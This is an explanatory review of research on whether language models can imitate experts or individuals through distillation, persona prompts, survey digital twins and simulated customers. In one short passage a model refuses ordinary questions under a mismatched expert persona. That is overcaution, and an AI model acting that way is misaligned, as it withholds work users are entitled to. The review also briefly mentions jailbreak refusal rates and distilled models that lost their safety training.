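A student model can score higher without working the way its teacher does. Part of good judgment is knowing which problems need more thought. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how much models write on each task with how long people take to do it. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the students' base models, but only 0.34 for the students. They had learned to write at length like R1, but not which tasks needed it.

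*ReJump* (2025) maps the steps in a reasoning trace as a tree. It found that students explore and check more than their base models, but also overthink more and lose track more often. As a result, a student can do worse than its base model on MATH-500 but better at Game of 24, a number puzzle where trying many combinations helps.

### What this means for human experts

People rarely write down their working as fully as these models do, so Du and colleagues asked former math contest competitors to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. The solutions averaged about 2,700 tokens, much longer than textbook solutions. After training on them, the 32B model solved 5.5% of the test problems. When trained on 50 QwQ traces for the same problems, it solved 19.3%.

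The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added headings such as "But wait...", then simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of the revisions did better than the first version. When another language model edited the last revision, the score rose to 10.0%, still below the 11.7% of the larger model without reasoning training.

Du and colleagues suggest that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so the text leaves out how they got there. The failure of the reordered version counts somewhat against this, unless the missing steps could no longer be recovered. They also point out that several people wrote the solutions in different styles, which would be less of a problem with a single expert. QwQ's traces may also have been closer to what the student could already write, because the two models belong to the same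 family. Fifty problems are too few to tell which explanation is right, or to rule out success with thousands of human traces.

A model's reasoning trace may not accurately record how it reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that developers often reward the final answer regardless of the reasoning before it. No program can mechanically check steps written in ordinary language, so researchers rarely test whether they are valid. The traces are still good training material. An expert's imperfect account of her own thinking might also be useful, but someone would have to record her thinking aloud.

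The bridge engineer's 150 opinions are closer to the written-up solutions that remained after Li and colleagues deleted all the working. Training on those solutions lowered the model's score by 4.7 points. Training on ordinary short solutions from another collection lowered its score on MATH-500 from 84.8% to 70.4%. Her opinions might not cause the same loss, because they give reasons and assessing bridges isn't competition mathematics. But the success of DeepSeek's student models is little reason to expect a good copy of her judgment from her published work alone.

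Even a full record of the engineer's working might produce a better engineer rather than a copy of her. Yu and colleagues trained one 4B model only on wrong answers to its training problems, yet its accuracy on those same problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. It had learned the teacher's way of working but often reached different answers from the ones in its training data. This is welcome in mathematics, where we can check the new answers against an answer key and see that they are right. A model trained on the engineer's working might also depart from her verdicts, including the unusual ones that make her worth consulting. Without a load test, the county could not tell whether the model had corrected her mistakes or lost her judgment.

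## Telling a model that it is an expert

The easiest way to make a model imitate an expert is to put a sentence such as "You are a world-class bridge engineer" before the question. That sentence contains no information about bridges, so it can't supply knowledge the model never learned, such as how cracks spread through steel.

Telling a model that it is an engineer can still change its answer. Technical terms, a formal layout or a written-out calculation may become more likely. A persona prompt can therefore bring out an ability that the model would not otherwise have used on that question. It can also bring out a bad habit, such as quoting statistics without a source.

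Most experiments with expert personas test only whether the answers get better, not whether they match a particular expert's.

### The Wharton experiment

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all suggest expert personas in their user guides. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested that advice in *Playing Pretend* (2025) on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are well behind current models.

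The models answered two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. One set, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score 65%. The other had 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law. Three others told it that it was a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

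On GPQA, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, the same was true of five of the six models, and in nine comparisons accuracy was significantly lower with a persona than without one.

The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better on MMLU-Pro with five of the expert personas. The engineering expert persona raised its score by 8.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.3 to 14.8). But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on GPQA from the young child persona, although there is no obvious reason for that persona to help with PhD-level chemistry. Basil and colleagues regard both results as quirks of particular models.

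Some personas made models perform worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given an expert persona from an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually on the stated grounds that it lacked the expertise. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA, and the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine.

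The design may have hidden a small benefit of calling the model an expert, because the test's standard instructions, which served as the baseline, already described it as "a very intelligent assistant".

In an earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested open models on 2,410 factual questions, using a larger set of 162 roles. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role. Picking the best role for each question afterwards would have raised accuracy considerably, but their methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing at random. This would be expected if changing the role mainly gives the model another attempt at the question.

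### Tone, format and refusals

Personas have clearer effects on how a model writes. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) of the University of Southern California tested six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote each persona at three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

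On MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description. On open-ended tasks, where another language model marked the answers out of ten, long personas raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming.

Two of their examples show how a persona changed the answers. One model had to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. With a professional writer persona, it added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list of points, and its mark rose from 7 to 9. Another model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it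 counted nine such outcomes instead of one, and its mark dropped from 9 to 1.5.

Giving one model a "safety monitor" persona raised its refusal rate for attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 53.2% to 70.9%. The persona's full description includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries" against harmful content, so it works partly by directly instructing the model to refuse.

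Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts during its original training on text, and tone, format and refusals later, when developers train it to follow instructions. A persona resembles those instructions, so it may strengthen the later habits and interfere with recall. Two of DeepSeek's student models provide some support for this. They refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues think distillation had erased their base models' safety training, which would leave no habit of refusing for a persona to strengthen.

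The evidence for lost recall is weaker. On MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D instead of having it write out an answer. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions when given the persona chosen for that subject, which described only a capable and helpful assistant. Forgetting some facts would not push a model below the 25% it would get by guessing, so the long prompt had probably disturbed how it chose a letter.

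Other studies of open-ended questions also found a trade-off. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions and another model mark the answers out of five. Choosing a suitable expert persona for each question raised the mark for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered the mark for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The personas helped slightly when people wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain, but made explanations of concepts worse.

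*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and compared answers with and without the role. On a 100-point scale, the role raised scores for depth of expertise by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but made no difference in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether the answers became more accurate depended on which model graded them. In all eight models, the role lowered the success rate at following explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a list of forbidden words, by 17 to 30 points.

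In one case, the user wanted a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model first gave a generic outline. When the researchers added the words "as a data scientist", its answer included a warning that the large volumes of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can cause swelling in an injured brain. The added words contain no medical information, so the model already had this knowledge and had left it out of its first answer.

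Giving the model a role also led to more unsupported details, most often statistics that looked invented. But the answers were longer too, and the increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

### Why it is easier to make a model worse

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told models to answer the same 100 school mathematics problems as a strong and as a weak middle school student, and averaged the results of three runs. The weak student's description listed typical difficulties and told the model to make realistic mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of their seven models.

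| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

Their explanation is that developers have already trained these models to answer as well as they can, so the models' default answers are close to a strong student's. A model can play a weak student by holding back ability it has, but a prompt to answer as an expert may call for ability it doesn't have.

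Some of these models already did so well on school mathematics that they had almost no room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because expert personas also brought no reliable gain on the harder questions that Basil and colleagues chose.

Some of the harm from a toddler persona may also come from the distraction of irrelevant text. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave models a name or a favourite colour. Scores fell on average, and in the worst case they dropped by almost 30 percentage points.

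Models also differ in how far they follow a low-knowledge persona. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to review its answers and revise them to fit the weak student better, its accuracy fell to 27%. OpenAI's o1 wrote quite differently as the two students but was right 99% of the time as either, so it took on the weak student's voice without losing its own ability.

### Studies in which personas helped

Early results were more encouraging. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reports that a teacher persona raised ChatGPT's accuracy on algebra problems from 53.5% to 63.8%. On a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. With the persona, ChatGPT went through the words one at a time instead of answering immediately.

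So the persona made the model use a method it already knew. Simply adding "Let's think step by step" raised the puzzle score to 53.2%. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter "less today". One reason may be that many newer models work through problems without being told to. Even older models did not always benefit. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) found that role-play prompts lowered Llama 3's performance on seven of twelve reasoning datasets.

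Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found that models did better when told to answer as experts in the subject of a question than as experts in another subject. But as Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out, the study didn't test the models without a persona, so the difference may have arisen because the right persona helped or because the wrong one did harm, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

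Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide some of the best evidence in favour of personas. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with clear right answers. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. A fixed persona such as "an expert in math" had no significant effect on average, but personas written for each question helped. These could be as narrow as an expert in Minoan civilization or in the properties of the ceiling function (which rounds a number up).

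Another language model had written those narrow personas after reading the questions, so they may have worked partly as hints by naming the relevant topic or concept. The gains were also small, about 0.8 percentage points for each step towards a narrower speciality.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Across 20 models and seven tests, expert personas beat the better of two ordinary prompts about two-thirds of the time. On algebra problems, one persona raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 23.2% to 67.3%.

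The two-thirds figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Khan and colleagues reported only the best combination of role and wording for each model and test. For most models they tried six persona prompts, with two roles in three positions. If all six were only as good as the two ordinary prompts, a persona prompt would still get the highest of the eight scores three times in four.

The scoring method may explain some of the largest changes. A program took the first thing in each reply that looked like an answer, so a prompt could change the score just by changing how the reply began. Gemma 3 12B's score of 23.2% was barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet the model solved about 85% of another set of school mathematics problems without a persona. When Gemma 2 9B answered the algebra questions as a poet, it scored 3.9%, far below chance.

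Khan and colleagues also replaced the word "expert" with "amateur" for six models on three tests, and the score fell in all 18 comparisons. They started from each model's best expert prompt, so most changes were likely to look harmful. But "amateur" usually lowered the score more than deleting "expert" did.

### A better answer or the expert's answer

These experiments compared the models' answers with an answer key or a list of qualities that a good answer should have. This measured the quality of the answers, but it couldn't measure how closely they matched a specific expert's, because prompts such as "a world-class physics expert" don't refer to a specific person. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8.9 points when told it was an engineering expert, but there was no specific engineer to compare its answers with.

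The same is true of the low-knowledge personas. Real students who are weak at mathematics make particular mistakes on particular problems, and a model could score 46% by making different ones. Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce how real students solve problems.

A persona that doesn't improve accuracy could still make a model's answers more like a named person's, including that person's mistakes. But giving the model only the bridge engineer's name would probably do little, because the name can only draw on what the model learned about her in training. It may have learned nothing about a county engineer, even if it learned a great deal about a philosopher as famous as Dennett.

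Ji and colleagues' results hint that personas capture voice more easily than judgment. The models they tested scored well for using a role's tone and vocabulary, but lower for reflecting its perspective and values. The human markers often disagreed about tone, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a survey design that could test how faithfully personas reproduce security specialists' answers, because each persona corresponds to a real participant. Other researchers have made similar comparisons by building personas from a person's own data or by prompting a model to answer as a named judge.

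## Simulated survey respondents and digital twins

Surveys make it easy to check how faithfully a model copies a real person, because researchers can ask both the same questions. Most survey questions have no correct answer, so the model only has to match the person's answer. The decisions are usually small, such as whether to support a policy or share an article, but researchers have compared thousands of people with their copies this way.

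### Silicon samples

In the first of these studies, published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of people's backgrounds and had it answer political survey questions as those people. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), Argyle's team reported that the model could reproduce how answers were distributed within demographic groups.

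A model can get a group's typical answer right and still make its members too similar. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same description support a new railway. If a model always gives the most likely answer, all 100 simulated people will support it. Ahn and colleagues measured this narrowing in four public datasets. In three of them, the spread (standard deviation) of the simulated answers to a typical question was only 49% to 63% of the spread of the human answers. In the fourth, Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 data, it was 99%, but that figure is based on only four questions.

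Narrow answers can also score better. In the railway example, the unanimous model agrees with 60 of the 100 people. A model that picked 60 supporters at random would reproduce the group's 60–40 split exactly, but it would agree with only about 52 people (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Scoring a model by its agreement with individuals can therefore favour one that gives the same answer for everyone.

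### Interviews with a thousand people

To copy individuals, researchers need to know much more about each of them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on social issues, and it asked follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later.

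The twins chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and participants chose their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. The study's best-known result, 85%, is the first figure divided by the second. It measures accuracy relative to people's own consistency, so it doesn't mean that the twins matched 85% of the answers. On the same scale, random guessing would score about 33%. Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, 14 points less than twins given the interviews.

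Park and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the way people spoke. They had a model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts and removed the speaker's wording. The score fell only from 85% to 83%. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript, wording and content alike, lowered it to 79%. Most of the predictive value came from what people had revealed about themselves rather than how they said it.

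The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. When it received both a person's interview and their answers to other survey questions, it matched their answers 72.8% of the time. People matched themselves 79.5% of the time, and giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. These twins also agreed more with their own person than with a simulation that had no personal information, while twins built from demographics alone agreed more with the simulation.

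Some of those matches were easy, because the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. That is a good prediction about the person's circumstances, but it doesn't require predicting any decision they would make.

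The participants made real decisions in five economic games, where they could keep, share or risk money. The interviews didn't help the twins predict these decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices were off by an average of 0.28 with an interview and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

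Three of the researchers, including Park, co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the analysis afterwards.

### The Columbia mega-study

Park and colleagues' interviews are not public, so a group based at Columbia University built an open dataset, Twin-2K-500. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Database Report*. Over four rounds, 2,058 Americans spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and purchases. The last round repeated 88 earlier questions.

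The Columbia researchers define accuracy as one minus the error as a share of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. People reproduced their own answers to the repeated questions with an accuracy of 0.817, and their twins scored 0.717.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a larger team (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then invited the same people back for a much broader test, with 19 new preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The topics included privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and hiring by algorithm. At least one study was completed by 1,784 people, and each twin answered the same questions as the person it modeled.

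| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Even a perfect twin probably could not have reached 1, because people are inconsistent. The 0.817 from the earlier dataset is a rough guide to the limit, but it comes from different questions. Whether the limit is 1 or 0.817, personal information added very little accuracy. A model given no information about a person achieved 88% of the full twins' advantage over random answers, and the difference in accuracy between twins given 14 facts and twins given 500 answers was within the range of chance.

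The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers. Using the full data raised it. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both say 3, while twins built from the full data might say 3 and 5. All four twins are one point off, but only the second pair are in the right order. Still, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

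The twins also differed from people in consistent ways. Their responses varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were more favorable to hiring by algorithm. They also often answered factual questions more accurately than people did. In the earlier dataset, 98.8% of twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, compared with about 10% of people. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with only 4% of twins.

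Twins were better at reproducing human biases when the experiment was famous. In a well-known published experiment, they strongly favoured whichever option was the default, as people do, but they didn't in a new experiment on the same bias. Peng and colleagues think the published result had probably leaked into the model's training data. If so, the twins were repeating what psychologists had written about people in general, much as the Dennett model could draw on positions Dennett had already published.

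Using a different model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested other models on the questions Toubia and colleagues had used. The models' average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. DeepSeek V4-Flash did better on one measure, reproducing 11 of 16 effects that psychologists look for in human decisions, while the other models reproduced between five and seven.

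### What an answer is made of

A model can score well on accuracy with almost no information about the person. Ahn and colleagues explain why by splitting each answer into four parts. The table does this for an invented respondent, Ana, who answers three questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
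| Should taxes pay for new railways? | 55 | +5 | +20 | −3 | 77 |
| Do you enjoy horror films? | 40 | +5 | −30 | +4 | 19 |
| Would you buy a used car online? | 35 | +5 | +10 | −2 | 48 |

The item mean is the average answer to the question. The person signal is Ana's general tendency to give higher answers than other people, so it is the same in every row. The person-by-item signal is the rest of her lasting difference from others on that question, such as her liking for railways or her dislike of horror films. Noise is whatever would change if somebody asked her again. Next month she might answer 84 to the railway question instead of 77, even though her underlying view was 80 both times.

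A program that used only the item means would answer 55, 40 and 35 for everyone, including Ana. Its answers would differ from hers by 22, 21 and 13 points, which is an accuracy of about 81%.

Ahn and colleagues ran this comparison on Twin-2K-500, the mega-study, Argyle and colleagues' political data, and a collection of 210 social science experiments. The item mean beat the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison somewhat favored the item mean, which is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, because most of the models had no such answers to learn from. But the result shows that a high accuracy score reveals little about how well a model captures an individual. Among 52 studies that used simulated people, Ahn and colleagues found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six used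 measures on which a program that gave everyone the same answer could do well.

The researchers then subtracted each item's mean and tested whether the model could predict how each person's answers differed from it. The model explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of that variation across the datasets, and 4.44% in the mega-study. When they reassigned each twin's predictions to another person, the explained variation fell to at most 0.036%. The twins therefore contained a little information about the people they represented.

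The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 show that most of the remaining variation is not noise, so noise does not rule out a better twin. Of the variation in people's differences from the item mean, 61.2% was stable from one occasion to the next and 38.8% was noise. Differences in how people responded to particular questions (the person-by-item signal) accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 stable percentage points, and differences in their general tendency to answer high or low (the person signal) accounted for only 6.4.

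The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, and would have recovered more if it had contained no noise. Most of what made people distinctive was therefore predictable from the right evidence. But earlier answers don't exist for questions a person has never been asked, and a twin is most useful for those questions.

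The twins did much better when their data was relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, about a quarter. On 29 questions about other matters, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The twins' data included each person's political party and ideology, which would help with questions about policy but not with most of the others.

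Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the data lacked what the model needed for the other questions or the model had failed to use it. But they found that a simple statistical method using the same records explained 15.35% of people's differences from the item mean in Twin-2K-500, while the language model explained 5.28%. The statistical method also used other participants' answers to each question, so it could learn which parts of a person's record mattered. The statistical model in Ye and colleagues' study of conversations had a similar advantage.

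Relevant data may also explain why Park and colleagues' newer twins clearly beat guessing the most common answer. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion and politics, and the interviews had covered many of the same topics. The scoring also differed, with Park and colleagues counting exact matches and Ahn and colleagues measuring distance. Ahn and colleagues did not analyse the interview data, so nobody has compared the two kinds of twin on the same test.

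### Why fine-tuning widened the spread but lost the individual

Fine-tuning a model on human answers can make its twins less alike while reducing the person-by-item signal they recover. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers from Twin-2K-500, and Ahn and colleagues examined how that version did in the mega-study. The spread of its answers to a typical question rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500 itself, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the signal from 5.67 points to 0.52.

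These results are compatible because the spread is a property of the whole set of answers. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the spread unchanged but remove all information about individuals. Similarly, training can teach a model that some people give extreme answers without teaching it which people do.

Adding variation that is unrelated to the individual makes the model worse at telling people apart. Ahn and colleagues calculate the share of the signal recovered as the squared covariance between the predictions and the real answers, divided by the product of their variances. (Covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together.) If fine-tuning left the covariance unchanged and only widened the predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, the recovered signal would be multiplied by (0.63 ÷ 0.93)², or 0.46. It would fall from 4.31 points to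 about 2.0, which accounts for most of the drop to the observed 1.71. The calculation is rough because the two spreads are medians across questions, but it suggests that the added variation had little to do with individual respondents.

Ahn and colleagues did not establish why the training had this effect. The model in the mega-study also became worse at predicting averages after fine-tuning. Its mean answer to a question was typically 20.3 points from the human mean, compared with 8.6 before.

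One possible reason is that the models were trained on some questions and tested on others. Another model in the analysis was trained on 170 of the 210 social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of people's differences from the mean in those experiments but only 0.73% in the other 40. An ordinary model without this training explained 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. A second training method, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, explained 1.83% in the other 40, about the same as no training.

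Park and colleagues had more success, but their training included the tasks they later tested the model on. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on participants' answers, interviews and surveys. Its predictions of people's personality scores correlated at 0.84 with the real scores, about the same as the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 achieved from a prompt. Its answers also had a more realistic spread. In the economic games, though, it gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

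### Simulated customers

Companies also use language models to play customers, so they can test or train a sales program without real people. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) argues that researchers usually check whether these simulators talk like people (*communicative fidelity*), and proposes also measuring whether they decide like people (*decision fidelity*). Earlier tests could hardly measure this, because they compared the simulators with paid volunteers who had been told what to buy or book, and so did not decide for themselves whether to make a purchase.

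Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and the customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them eventually paid. Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points, gave Claude the conversation so far and a short profile of the parent, and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

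On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps too keen for parents who later paid and 0.40 steps too keen for parents who never paid. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9%. For simulated non-buyers, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. One parent wrote that they were busy, but the simulated version asked how much the service cost. The simulator didn't produce extra sales, since the share of messages rated as deciding to buy was 4.3% for both real and simulated messages.

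Chen instructed the simulator that customers may be bored, impatient or uninterested, and the overall bias almost disappeared, going from +0.24 to −0.04. But the simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen and the buyers were now too reluctant, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. The instruction enabled the simulator to imitate a customer refusing without enabling it to predict which customers would refuse.

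That gap is weaker evidence of a fault than Chen suggests. A customer may know that the family can't afford the service, or that their daughter has already met someone, whereas Chen argues that the simulator has all the information it needs because it is given the same conversation. Even if a simulator correctly predicted how the average parent in that position would respond, it would seem too keen compared with parents who later declined and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The instructed simulator shows roughly this pattern. Like the twins in the surveys, it may have been missing facts about the individual that no prompt could supply.

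The original simulator made parents too keen on average, which is harder to excuse. After the sales agent made a pitch, the parent appeared to be considering a purchase in 75% of simulated messages but only 45% of real ones. A company that trained its agent on these simulated parents would teach it to push harder than real parents would tolerate. The evidence comes from one company in one country, and no human checked the rating model's results. However, the same pattern appeared with a rating model from a different developer and with a different simulator.

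### When averages are enough

A correlation of 0.2 is low, but the alternatives may not be much better. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that needs some people's answers to a question before it can predict anyone else's. With full data on each participant, XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and from about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins used no answers to the new questions. Even with answers from 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29.

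This is the best defence of the twins in the mega-study. It suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the data, and that 500 standard survey answers contain limited information about how somebody will respond to something new. It is a weaker defence of using a twin in a person's place, because the person's actual answers remain just as hard to predict.

For many uses, such as choosing between two advertisements or testing the wording of a leaflet, it is enough to know how people will respond on average. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. That could be useful for a first look at an idea, but adding more twins won't remove an error they all share.

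Models built for groups may do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents one that needs no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. On unseen questions from families of surveys it had trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for the national figures alone. It also predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. On another set of new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 came closer to the real answers than the model did.

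In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined methods for replacing some human participants by combining a few real answers with many simulated ones. The real answers can correct an error in the twins' average. But the simulated answers make an estimate more precise only if they also predict which people will be above or below average, and the twins gave little information about this. Newer models and richer personal data did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed.

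Peng and colleagues suggest treating today's twins as well-informed advisers rather than copies of their owners. The twins that correctly stated how many African countries belong to the United Nations did not answer as most of their owners did, but they would be more useful to someone who wanted the correct number.

### From ordinary respondents to experts

In the bridge engineer's case, the item mean corresponds to the verdict most engineers would reach on the same bridge. A copy that always gave that verdict could often agree with her, like the program that always answers "open". To test whether a copy has captured more than the common verdict, researchers would need to have other engineers assess the same bridges, then score the copy on the cases where she disagrees with them.

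The two personal signals also have counterparts in her judgment. She may be stricter than her colleagues about every bridge, which a copy could learn from a fairly small number of verdicts. She may also treat a particular kind of case differently from them, such as a long crack that has stopped growing. Among ordinary respondents, differences of this second kind accounted for about 8.5 times as much variation as general tendencies did, and the models mostly missed them.

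The proportions could be quite different for experts. Shared training and professional standards might make engineers more alike and more consistent than people answering questions about horror films, so a copy might miss less. None of these studies measured that, which would require a group of experts to judge the same set of cases twice.

An expert's published work has an advantage over the data in most of these experiments because it concerns the subject of the test. The engineer's opinions are all about bridges, whereas the twins often had to predict a person's reaction to a news story from a personality questionnaire. Relevance mattered more than volume in several of the studies. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's personality scores, using a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as using all their data. But even on the policy questions, where the twins' data was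 most relevant, the model missed about three-quarters of what was distinctive about each person's answers.

People's earlier answers to the same question were the best predictor of their answers. The nearest equivalent for an expert is their past decisions on similar cases. Researchers have tried to learn one scientist's preferences from as few as 15 recorded comparisons. How much such records help depends on how similar the cases are, and the engineer has no earlier verdict on a crack like the county's.

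## Copying how scientists approach a problem

A scientist's papers show how one person dealt with a series of problems nobody had yet solved, so they are closer to a record of judgment than survey answers are. Gu and colleagues used such papers to test whether a model given a researcher's earlier work approaches a new problem as that researcher did.

### How the test worked

All 217 researchers work in AI. Gu and colleagues chose prominent people and used only papers on which the person was the first author, who usually contributes most of the ideas. They grouped each person's papers by topic and reserved the newest topic for testing, so the test papers were typically about two years newer than the others. Doctoral students prepared the papers of 100 researchers by hand, and software prepared the others. The main results are based on the 100 researchers whose papers were prepared by hand.

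The researchers extracted four passages from each paper's introduction: the background, the motivation (the gap the author saw), the approach (the general idea) and the solution (what the author built and tested). The model received the background of a test paper and had to write the approach and solution. In most conditions it also saw two other papers, reduced to the same four passages. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then scored each answer's similarity to the real paper from 1 to 5. A 3 means the answer addressed the right problem with a clearly different method, and a 4 means it had the same core idea as the paper.

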